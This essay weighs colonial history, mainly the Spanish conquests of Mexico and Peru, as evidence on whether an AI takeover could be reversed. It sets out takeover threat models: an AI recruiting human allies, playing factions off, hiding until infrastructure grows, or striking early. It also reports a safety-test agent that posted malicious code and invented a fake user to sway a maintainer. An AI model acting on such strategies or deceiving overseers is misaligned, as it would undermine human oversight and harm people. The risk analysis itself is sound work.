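# Colonial conquest as evidence on whether subjugation by AI could be reversed

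## The question and the history it draws on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursuing their own goals seize decisive power over humanity. Many writers on the subject think nobody could undo it. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, an article in an introductory series, gives the usual reason. Pandemics, environmental disasters and even nuclear wars end, and would probably leave part of civilization alive to recover. An AI that took power for its own long-term purposes would remain and work against any recovery that interfered with them.

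Colonial history bears on the claim because colonial rule also had to be maintained over time. Between the sixteenth century and the twentieth, European states ruled much of the Americas, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and their officials, soldiers and settlers worked hard to keep it that way. They were intelligent, learned from revolts and usually had better weapons, but most of the empires still ended. Colonial rule was a form of subjugation, which here means lasting rule over a people who did not consent to it and cannot readily end it, and an AI takeover with human survivors would be another.

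An AI with long-term goals would have a reason to keep power, since power helps with nearly any goal, but that doesn't mean it would succeed. The kings of Spain had strong reasons to keep Peru, and Spain still lost it in the 1820s. AISafety.info is therefore too quick to call permanent control an inherent feature of this kind of takeover.

The same article also argues that everyone might die. An AI might kill people deliberately, for instance because they could build a second AI to compete with it. Or a very advanced machine civilization might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of capturing the sun's energy or changing the atmosphere. In either case, nobody would be left to regain control. Colonial history is mainly evidence about the other possibility, that people survive under AI rule.

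### What an AI takeover would be

The usual worry starts from misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Developers can build such a system by accident, because they train AI models by rewarding high scores, and a model can learn to get high scores without adopting the developers' goals. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an article for Forbes Australia, reports an example from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project to complete a task. When the human maintainer stood in the way, the agent invented a second user to argue that the code was acceptable.

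The example comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the now standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano, when asked, put the risk at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published the same month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk for the next year alone nearer to 10% than to 1%. These figures are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. They also show how fast opinion has moved. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report's view, as reported by Computer Weekly, was that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control.

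Christiano's definition of a takeover, which Wells quotes, is useful because it is so political. AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that the survivors would have lost their self-determination. But the definition does not specify how long this would last. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. The dispute is over whether a takeover would have to be strict.

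In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales considers what people would lose if AI systems gained great power, and distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is subjection to someone's illegitimate power over what one does. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's say in the decisions that shape civilization. A people can suffer one without the others. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them, but are disenfranchised because AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. The losses of colonial subjects varied in much the same way. A Mexican village under Spanish rule might keep its fields and choose its own officers while having no say in how the empire was run, and a conscript in a silver mine had lost much more.

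Bales also shows that powerful AI would not automatically leave humans powerless. When a researcher finds a cure for cancer, for example, both the researcher and the patients gain power to do things. On this account, the case for serious human loss is strongest if AI systems have goals that stretch over long periods and vast resources, because such systems would always have a reason to take more. An AI would have most reason to rule people directly while it was strong enough to overpower them but still weak enough to profit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI that outgrew this range might leave people alone, particularly if its goals were modest, and their disempowerment would then be temporary. If its goals were not modest, it might take the resources people live on without ruling them. Bales regards the case for the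 most radical outcomes as speculative and the matter as unsettled.

### The history in outline

Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492. Hernán Cortés and many native allies conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro's men seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Peru in 1532, though Spanish forces did not take the last Inca refuge, at Vilcabamba, until 1572. Thirteen of Britain's American colonies broke away in 1776. Haiti became independent in 1804, after enslaved people there had overthrown their French masters, and by the end of 1825 Spain and Portugal had lost nearly all of their colonies on the American mainland. Europeans conquered most of Africa later. In 1880 they ruled little of it beyond the coasts, Algeria and the far south, but by 1914 they ruled everything except Ethiopia and Liberia. Decolonization, the end of a home country's formal rule over its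 colonies, followed in most of Africa and Asia in the decades after 1945.

The last of these changes was large and quick. The United Nations says that 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived under colonial rule in 1945. More than 80 former colonies have since become independent, and fewer than 2 million people live in the 17 territories still on its list. The list is a narrow measure, though. Some territories left it by merging with another state or entering into free association with one. It also leaves out peoples who live inside independent states that settlers founded, such as the Navajo in the United States or the Māori in New Zealand.

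### Three kinds of recovery

"Recovery" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about what colonial history proves comes from conflating them. Demographic recovery is the regrowth of a people's population. Cultural recovery is the return of its language, beliefs and knowledge. Political recovery is the return of self-rule. It also matters who recovers, as Mexico's history shows.

Mexico became independent in September 1821, just over three hundred years after the Aztec capital fell. Agustín de Iturbide, who brought independence about, was a creole (a person of European descent born in the colonies) and an officer who had spent years fighting earlier rebels for the Spanish crown. He promised to protect the Catholic Church and offered the throne of the new country to the king of Spain. When no Spanish prince came, Iturbide took the throne himself.

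The territory of Mexico gained self-rule, and creoles took most of the high offices. No Aztec state returned, nor did the state of Tlaxcala, which had fought on Cortés's side. Native Mexicans became citizens with formally equal rights, which had some value, but they lost the separate legal standing that colonial villages had used to defend their common land. A law of 1856 ordered villages to break up that land. Benito Juárez, who had grown up speaking Zapotec and led the party that passed the law, became president two years later.

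The other two kinds of recovery followed different timelines. After a terrible collapse, the native population had been growing since the seventeenth century, long before Spain left. After independence, the constitution of 1824 made Catholicism the national religion and banned all others, including the old native ones. More than seven million Mexicans still speak an indigenous language, but Spanish is the language of government and of most of the country.

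Mexico counts as a failure of colonial control because Spain lost it, but it is a much weaker example of a conquered people freeing itself. The rebels who prevailed in 1821 came largely from the ruling side. The nearest AI counterpart might be one group of AI systems escaping the control of another, with humans no freer than before.

### Permanence, existential catastrophe and lock-in

The argument about AI requires subjugation to be permanent, meaning that nobody reverses it for as long as the subjugated group or its descendants could exist. For humanity as a whole, that could be millions of years, so three hundred years of subjugation is not enough to count as permanent.

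The standard term for losses on this scale is existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. Lasting AI rule over human survivors would be an unrecoverable dystopia.

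An AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if recovery were possible, provided the chance of recovery was very small. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship with technology so advanced that it will very probably last until humans die out, but with a chance of around 1% that someone overthrows it. If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has not reduced it. Greaves thinks this is the wrong answer, and it is hard to disagree. A definition has to take into account how likely the good and bad futures are. A few successful revolts in history would therefore not refute the claim that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but a high rate of recovery under comparable conditions would count heavily against it.

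Greaves adds that someone judging a takeover soon after it happened could not be certain it was permanent. A Mexican noble in 1550 was in much the same position, since Spanish rule looked solid then and lasted another 271 years before it ended.

Writers on AI often use the term lock-in for the moment when the long-term future becomes fixed in some respect. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give the example of a totalitarian regime that AI helps to keep in place for an extremely long time. Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject this definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) because "impossible to change" raises the question "impossible for whom?", which often has no good answer. Suppose a regime runs on AI systems that hold all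 the weapons, and their designers made them averse to changing the regime. The systems could end the regime tomorrow in the sense that they have the power to, but their aversion means they never will.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define lock-in by prediction. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and afterwards a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. They use the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours. They concede that this definition treats a rash decision to freeze society's values the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and is unlikely to change its mind.

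Theirs is the better tool for colonial history. Iturbide and officers like him could have turned on Spain in any year of their careers. Spanish rule was stable because they stayed loyal, until their defection ended it. An observer who knew enough about such officers would not have called Spanish rule locked in, even if villagers saw no hope of ending it.

### Two arguments from the same history

The end of the colonial empires can support a hopeful argument about AI or leave room for a pessimistic one. The hopeful one goes like this:

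1. Colonial rulers were intelligent adversaries who tried to keep control of the peoples they had conquered.
2. Most of them eventually lost it.
3. An AI that had taken over would also be an intelligent adversary trying to keep control.
4. So an AI might lose control too.

The likeness covers method as well as motive. Cortés needed native allies, and *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI could also recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. An AI that came to power this way might keep depending on its allies for a while, and they could change their minds.

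The claim that rulers tried and failed to keep control does not fit every case. France fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria, but Britain left many of its later colonies with little fighting. Where a government could have held on but decided it was not worth the effort, the colony's freedom came partly from a change of mind in the ruling country. Such cases are encouraging about AI only if an AI's aims or calculations could change similarly. The second premise also leaves out the Mexican problem, which is that a ruler can lose control without the conquered people gaining it.

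The pessimistic argument accepts that the empires fell and denies that this is any comfort:

1. Colonial rule ended for particular reasons, such as pressure from rival powers, changes of leadership, and soldiers and officials who switched sides.
2. Those reasons would be absent under AI rule.
3. So the end of colonial rule gives no reason to expect that AI rule would end.

Most of the support for its second premise comes from work on why states have been unstable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss the main causes. One is foreign invasion. Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire had stood for about a century when the Spaniards and their allies attacked it. A single world power would have no foreigners to fear. Another cause is that leaders grow old and die, but AI systems need not age and can keep copies of themselves in many places. New technology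 also favours new values, as farming favoured hierarchy, but it is unlikely to free a powerless group from a ruler who is already far ahead and can use the same inventions. Finally, rebellions succeed when the regime's supporters desert it or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. AI systems that reliably shared the regime's goals would not desert, and a big enough gap in power would prevent rebels from winning without deserters.

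Another cause often cited is that rulers need the people they rule. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well over the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and that this is about to change. Colonial history gives reason to doubt that being needed generally leads to good treatment, since Spain needed native miners in Peru and treated them appallingly. But people whose labour an empire needs at least have something to withhold, and people under a sufficiently capable AI might have nothing to withhold.

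It is unclear how much each of these causes contributed. For example, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite differing evidence on how much the death of leaders matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so agelessness may help a ruler less than one might suppose.

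They argue that an extremely stable regime is feasible once AI can do everything people can do, but say little about how likely one is. They assume that the regime starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and that its AI systems faithfully serve its goals. They are less certain that the AI systems would be faithful, and would remain so, than they are about the rest of the argument. A misaligned AI that had only just seized power might have neither advantage, at least at first.

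The pessimistic argument can also be sound without establishing what AISafety.info claims. If the causes that freed the colonies would all be missing under AI rule, colonial history is no longer evidence that people could recover. But concluding that recovery is impossible requires the further premise that nothing else could end AI rule. The hopeful argument requires that at least one of the things that ended colonial rule could also end AI rule, while people were still alive to benefit and without handing them over to a different AI. It doesn't require an AI to resemble the Spanish empire in general.

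## How small forces conquered large empires

Both arguments concern what happens after the conqueror has won. Much of the worry about AI depends on an earlier step, in which a small party with better technology takes control of a much larger society. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the usual examples. Kokotajlo (2020) brought them into the debate about AI in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* and added a third, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean. Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts AI development and is not a historian, and his essay began as an afternoon spent reading encyclopedia articles, but its claims are clear enough to test against what historians have written.

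### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés reached the Mexican coast in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, by Kokotajlo's count. The governor of Cuba had sent him to explore and trade, and he had no authority to conquer anyone. The Aztec empire, which lay inland, had several million subjects. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake. Kokotajlo puts its population at more than 200,000, though some historians think it was much smaller.

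Cempoala, a coastal town that resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, was the first to join Cortés and supplied warriors and porters. His most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had been trying to subdue for decades. Tlaxcala decided to join the Spaniards only after it and the Otomi people on its northern frontier had fought them in September 1519 (Carballo 2021, *Native conquistadors*). Tlaxcala brought tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a safe base and knowledge of how armies in the region fought.

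Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November. He had about 250 Spaniards left, many of them badly hurt, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the historian Matthew Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. In the traditional account, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for months. Then the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force about twice the size of his. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and took over his men. While he was away, his lieutenant Pedro de Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and accounts disagree about who killed him. On the last night of June 1520, the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fought their way out of the city with heavy losses.

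At that point the conquest had failed. The remains of the army retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could easily have destroyed it but renewed the alliance instead. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. Over the winter and spring, the allies took or won over the cities around the lake. Kokotajlo puts the army that began the siege of the capital in May 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards, with 16 cannons and 13 boats, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Ranges this wide are little better than guesses, but even by the lowest estimate of native allies, only about one attacker in eighty was Spanish. The city fell in August.

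### Peru, 1532–1536

Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The empire was much bigger than the Aztec one and was just coming out of a civil war. An epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years earlier, and two other sons, Atahualpa and Huascar, had fought for the throne. Atahualpa had won and was camped with a large army near the town of Cajamarca when the Spaniards arrived. They said they came in peace, and he agreed to meet them in the town square. Pizarro's men ambushed his retinue there, killed a great many people and took Atahualpa alive.

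Atahualpa's generals held back for fear of getting him killed, and Pizarro gave orders through him for months. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom in gold and silver and then executed him anyway. They allied with Inca nobles who had hated Atahualpa, entered the capital, Cuzco, in November 1533, and installed another of Huayna Capac's sons, Manco Inca, as a puppet emperor. In 1536 Manco escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and he withdrew to Vilcabamba, where he founded a smaller Inca state.

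Native soldiers were as important in Peru as in Mexico. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent histories of the conquests, including R. Alan Covey's on Peru. Covey stresses the Andean soldiers and the Africans who fought alongside the Spaniards, and the strategic marriages that Andean noblewomen made with leading Spaniards. Sebastián de Belalcázar, who led the Spanish advance into the north of the Inca empire, had thousands of Cañari warriors with him.

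### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

The Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498. Within a decade, Albuquerque and the king of Portugal had a plan to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean's trade and shut out everyone else. In 1510 Albuquerque took Goa, on India's west coast, lost it to the sultanate of Bijapur within months, and retook it in November with the help of a local Hindu captain. In 1511 he captured Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China, with roughly 1,200 men. He took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. He made these conquests without the help of an epidemic or civil war. Kokotajlo notes that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, that his enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles, and that he could not have succeeded without local allies.

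These were remarkable victories, but Albuquerque wanted harbours and did not try to rule empires. Bijapur lost Goa but governed the country behind it for another 176 years, until the Mughals conquered Bijapur. Of the three examples, Malacca best supports Kokotajlo's argument, because a rich state lost its capital to a much smaller force. But the sultan escaped, and his heirs ruled from Johor, further down the peninsula.

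### How a small advantage can grow

A common objection to the idea of an AI takeover is that a new AI would start out in one laboratory, with little money and no army. On this view, it could take over the world only if its intelligence or weapons made it stronger than everyone else combined.

In the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo replies that conquest is largely a matter of getting people to obey. A conqueror does this by beating rivals in battle and by becoming the leader people expect everyone else to follow, which game theorists call a Schelling point. He can start small and fight one opponent at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals join without a fight.

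A hypothetical example shows how much a small force could grow by absorbing the armies it defeats. Suppose a hundred cities have equal armies, and a newcomer can beat any one of them but no two together. Half of each beaten army joins the newcomer, and there are no casualties. After two victories, the newcomer has the strength of two cities. After sixty-six, it is as strong as the thirty-four remaining cities combined, having started with about 1% of the total strength. But if any two cities had joined forces at the beginning, the newcomer would have lost. The result also depends on the beaten soldiers staying loyal, which they might not do once they saw that the newcomer could conquer every city.

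People discussing Kokotajlo's talk said it is strange that nobody has ever conquered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. One participant replied that empires become harder to hold together as they grow, because messages take longer to arrive, more languages get in the way, and people feel less solidarity when no strong enemy is near. Another observed that large premodern empires seem to have peaked at around 60 million people. The Mongol empire grew well beyond that and split within a generation. So conquest does make further conquest easier, but every empire has stopped expanding at some point. Whether an AI would also stop depends on whether it would have the same trouble with distance and loyalty.

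Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need only an edge over its opponents about as large as the conquistadors had over theirs, not fundamentally new weapons. People advised by an AI could defeat people without such advice, and the AI could end up in charge, so the conflict might not look like humans against machines.

### Weapons and experience

Steel and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage in battle. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron, and Aztec blades of volcanic glass did little damage to steel armour. Neither empire's infantry had faced cavalry before. The 13 boats that Cortés had built for the lake around Tenochtitlan helped to cut off the city's food and water.

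Even with this advantage, the Spanish were far from invincible. In the talk, Kokotajlo points out that their guns took two minutes to reload, that many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour because it was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that the army came close to annihilation several times. In the essay, he imagines Cortés finding 500 local warriors, giving them all his equipment, training them to use it and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did.

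On this account, the conquered empires would have lacked experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for most of a century. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before sailing. The Incas apparently knew nothing about the fate of the Aztecs, which helps explain why Atahualpa walked into the square at Cajamarca.

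But the 500 warriors would also have lacked reinforcements. Kokotajlo says that the conquerors more or less managed without support from home, which is true of support from the Spanish state, but other Spaniards did reinforce them. Cortés lost hundreds of men in 1520 and still had twice his original number a year later, because he had gained men from Narváez's army and then from a series of ships from the Caribbean. His small force had a much larger society behind it, so if the Aztecs had killed him, someone else would probably have tried again.

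Opponents can also erode an advantage in experience. Dyck reports that Covey's history has examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Incas were learning quickly, but by the time they used what they had learned in a general rebellion, the Spaniards held Cuzco and had many native allies.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, which was that people in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases from across the Atlantic. Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He contrasted this with Africa, most of which Europeans did not conquer until the late nineteenth century. Africans had long lived with many of the same diseases as Europeans, and malaria killed European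 invaders until they had quinine. If Barnett is right, Mexico and Peru show what a pandemic can do to a society, but they are weak evidence of what a small group can achieve with somewhat better weapons and diplomacy.

Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque won without help from disease. He added that even if disease had destroyed 90% of the empires' strength, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett disputed this arithmetic, arguing that a society that has lost 90% of its people is much less than a tenth as strong as before, because nobody knows who is in command, the harvest fails, and the survivors are sick, grieving and frightened. They disagree about whether a society's power shrinks in proportion to its population or collapses once losses pass some point.

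Kokotajlo at first partly conceded, adding a caveat to the essay that small forces could conquer large regions "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, Kokotajlo withdrew the concession and declared the original claims correct.

The timing of events in Mexico gives that retraction some support. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and entered Tenochtitlan before smallpox reached Mexico. The disease then killed his allies as well as his enemies, and this first epidemic killed far less than 90% of the population. But the Spaniards' campaign before the epidemic ended with them fleeing for their lives. It counts as a success only if Cortés had really ruled Mexico through a captive emperor, and the main source for that claim is Cortés himself. One of the histories Kokotajlo read was by William Prescott, who wrote in the 1840s and took much of the conquerors' story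 at face value. Dyck's review is largely about historians' efforts since then to move beyond Prescott's account.

The other two campaigns don't show whether a small force could conquer an empire without help from disease. Albuquerque had no such help, but he didn't conquer an empire. In Peru, the effects of the epidemic are hard to separate from those of the civil war, since the deaths of the emperor and his heir in the epidemic set off the war that divided the Incas.

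Disease alone did not bring down Tenochtitlan, and the allied army was so large that it might have won without smallpox. Kokotajlo should still have kept the caveat, because both of the empires that fell were in serious disorder at the time. Disease probably helped Spain more in the following decades, when repeated epidemics weakened its allies and enemies alike.

### Whose war was it?

Restall's more basic objection to the story of a small force conquering an empire is that most of the conquerors were native. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the book views the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives".

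A passage from that book, reproduced in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012), shows how long native participation lasted. In 1560 the rulers of Huejotzingo, a city near Tlaxcala, reminded the king of Spain that their men had marched with the Spaniards to Michoacán, Oaxaca, Guatemala and elsewhere, and that "we never abandoned or left them". They were writing to ask for favours, and falsely claimed that no one else had gone. When the Spaniards came to the Maya town of Calkini in 1541 to receive its submission, warriors from the Valley of Mexico arrived ahead of them and collected the tribute. The Maya who recorded the event regarded these warriors as foreigners, just like the Spaniards, and would not have thought of all "Indians" as being on the same side.

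Restall's later book goes further, according to Cañizares-Esguerra. In Restall's account, the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and took the Spaniards to Cholula, where a massacre of the city's lords followed. Cortés told the king that he had been preventing treachery, but Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the killing because Cholula had recently deserted their alliance for the Aztecs. Restall also argues that Moctezuma was never a prisoner and kept the Spaniards near his zoo and gardens as curiosities that added to his prestige. He describes the final siege as a war among the region's noble families, in which leading families of Texcoco, a great city on the lake, changed sides and formed a new alliance with Tlaxcala. According to HistoryNet, Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive.

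Kokotajlo asks why the conquistadors could play local factions against each other, and why no ambitious local ruler exploited the Spaniards' own quarrels in the same way. Restall would answer that local rulers did exploit the Spaniards. Tlaxcala had been losing a long war, and it used the Spaniards, with their horses and cannons, to destroy its enemy within two years.

Tlaxcala's leaders then discovered that they had misjudged their Spanish allies. Carballo suggests that they had reason to expect Spanish rule to resemble Aztec rule, which taxed conquered cities but mostly left their governments, religions and economies alone. Spain was beginning to build an empire that interfered much more, and its allies had no experience of that kind of rule.

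Restall's version sometimes overcorrects. His zoo theory is ingenious, but there is very little evidence of what Moctezuma was thinking. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without winning, so the Spaniards must have added something that mattered. And if others had controlled the Spaniards throughout, it is hard to explain why Spaniards were governing Mexico in 1550. Cañizares-Esguerra objects that Restall treats cruelty as exclusively Spanish and so ends up denying native lords responsibility for massacres they led.

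The historian Federico Navarrete says that the Mexicans conquered themselves, and counts everyone who allied with the Spaniards as in some sense a victor. Mejias (2024), in *Uses and Abuses of the Conquista*, finds this illuminating but points out that the alliances' gains and losses were shared very unequally, so many of the allies lost. Stefan Rinke, another historian in Dyck's review, thinks some peoples in central Mexico lived better for a while after their old masters fell.

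In 1521 a coalition of native states, with about a thousand Spaniards in it, destroyed Tenochtitlan. Over the next few decades, the Spaniards came to dominate the coalition. Saying that a small group conquered an empire is wrong about the fall of Tenochtitlan but roughly right about the decades that followed. Those decades are the more worrying precedent for AI, because Tlaxcala and its neighbours were never conquered by a stronger army, but helped a weaker partner win and then could not get rid of it.

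### What human allies might do for an AI

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, says in an interview with Patel (*Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*) that the Spaniards would have perished in a straight fight with everyone at once. But they had enough of an advantage to win local battles, so discontented groups could gather around them. Locals then did most of the work of overthrowing the Aztecs, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated those allies too. Shulman thinks human factions could plausibly do much of the work of subjugating humanity in the same way, each just trying to get through the situation as well as it could.

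Subjugation can result even if nobody involved wants it. Tlaxcala's leaders wanted to beat Tenochtitlan, and sheltering Cortés in 1520 was a reasonable decision given what they knew. A government or company that accepted an AI's help against a rival might be reasoning equally well. Others can stop the newcomer while it is weak, but that is also when it looks most useful and least dangerous.

Some allies turned on the Spaniards. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala joined Pedro de Alvarado against their neighbours the K'iche', then rose against him. Dyck describes new evidence that the Kaqchikel king Cahí Ymox led a second uprising between 1533 and 1535. Both uprisings failed. By then the Spaniards had other native allies to use against the Kaqchikel, including men from Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan itself.

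The comparison with AI is limited here because the Tlaxcalans had never heard of a European colony, while people today know what happened to Tlaxcala. That knowledge ought to make people warier, but a faction afraid of losing to its rivals may take the deal anyway.

### Conquests that failed

A few spectacular victories prove little if a great many similar attempts failed. In the essay, Kokotajlo denies that they did, arguing that the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell, and that there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. When someone raised the question after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

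Albuquerque failed more often than the essay acknowledges. In 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan, Albuquerque attacked Aden, the port that commands the entrance to the Red Sea, with some 2,500 men. The scaling ladders broke under the soldiers' weight, the defenders drove off those who had got over the wall, and he sailed away. Without Aden, Portugal could never close the Red Sea, and spices continued to reach Egypt and Venice by that route. An assault on Calicut in 1510 had gone worse, killing the nobleman who led it and badly wounding Albuquerque.

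In the Americas, Narváez recovered from his defeat by Cortés and landed in Florida in 1528. He marched about 300 men inland, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Hernando de Soto followed in 1539 with around 600 men and over 200 horses. His expedition conquered nothing, he died by the Mississippi, and about half of his men got out alive. Alvarado tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Dyck recounts how his expedition crossed the Andes in the snow, with a dreadful loss of native lives, and found that Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro had got there first. The Spanish crown granted Venezuela to the Welsers, a German banking family, who ran a colony there from 1528 until they lost it in 1556.

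These cases are evidence against the theory that expeditions failed for lack of experience. De Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, and Alvarado had fought throughout the conquest of Mexico, so both knew as much about conquering American peoples as anyone at the time.

Kokotajlo could fairly answer that de Soto and Narváez found no empire to conquer. Small forces did best against large, centralized and resented states. The Aztecs and Incas each had a ruler whose capture or death threw the state into confusion, a tribute system that a conqueror could take over, and many subjects who wanted a change. Conquest was much slower where power was more scattered. The Maya had no single capital to take, and in the 1690s Spaniards with Maya troops were still fighting independent Maya in what is now northern Guatemala, as Far Outliers' excerpt from Restall relates.

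Morocco is a better test of what the Portuguese could do to a nearby, well-armed state without help from epidemics. They took the port of Ceuta in 1415 and several others later. In 1437 they attacked Tangier, but their army was surrounded and they left behind a prince as a hostage. He died in captivity. In 1578 King Sebastian invaded with a large army, lost nearly all of it in one day and died in the battle. Two years later the king of Spain took over Portugal.

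The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Morocco was more typical than Mexico, because Europeans had no general military superiority over the major states of Asia and Africa before the late eighteenth century. Europeans relied on keeping to the sea, which those states cared less about, deferring to powerful rulers on land, and finding local partners. The great conquerors in the Old World during this period were Asian dynasties such as the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Manchus.

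The claim that failures were few is therefore wrong. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes bring down a much larger state if that state is divided and the force can find allies. Cortés and Pizarro both did this in the Americas, though the two cases are not fully independent because Pizarro was copying Cortés. They show that such a conquest is possible, but they don't provide a sensible estimate of how often it would happen.

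### Striking too early

Rivalry pushed the conquistadors to take risks. Cortés knew that the governor of Cuba wanted him arrested and that other Spaniards would gladly take his place, so waiting for a stronger army was also risky. Alvarado crossed the mountains in winter conditions because he was racing rivals. The economist James Miller has pointed out that such competition may make a conqueror attack too early and lose. An AI that expected another AI to overtake it might attempt a takeover despite poor odds, because its odds would be worse later.

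Shulman similarly observes in the interview with Patel that a takeover would be much easier for an AI that stayed hidden while people built more and more infrastructure for it. Some AIs might still move sooner, because a later generation of AI would otherwise replace them or because people might discover them while they waited.

Rivalry among the Spaniards did not save the Aztecs. Cortés gambled and won, and the army sent to stop him ended up strengthening him. Early Spanish failures did not save them either. In 1517 Maya warriors at Champotón, on the coast of Yucatán, killed more than fifty men of a Spanish expedition and fatally wounded its leader, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba. Another expedition came the next year, and Cortés came the year after that. The Maya had no way of reaching Cuba, where the expeditions set out, so they could not prevent the next one and had to defeat each one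 that came. A failed attempt by an AI would be good news mainly if people used the warning to prevent another.

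## How much control the conquerors had

When Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, the thousand or so Spaniards in the victorious army had to work out how to live off several million people whose languages hardly any of them spoke. Controlling a society takes more than defeating its army. A ruler must be able to make people pay, work and obey year after year, find out when they don't, and stop them from combining against him. Spain could do some of these things almost at once but never managed others. Native people did most of the governing, which allowed a small number of Europeans to rule a much larger population. By 1570, according to the World History Encyclopedia, about 100,000 Europeans governed more than 10 million native people across Spain's overseas territories.

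### Native lords and the encomienda

Indirect rule means governing a conquered people through its own leaders and institutions. In *Encomenderos españoles y British residents*, García Martínez (2011) estimates that the Spaniards found about a thousand small states in central and southern Mexico and the Maya lands. Each had a hereditary lord, a territory and a working system of tribute. Cortés left most of the lords in place. Where one had died, he usually appointed a relative whom local people would accept as the heir. Smallpox killed so many lords that people came from distant places to have Cortés settle disputed successions, according to one of his soldiers.

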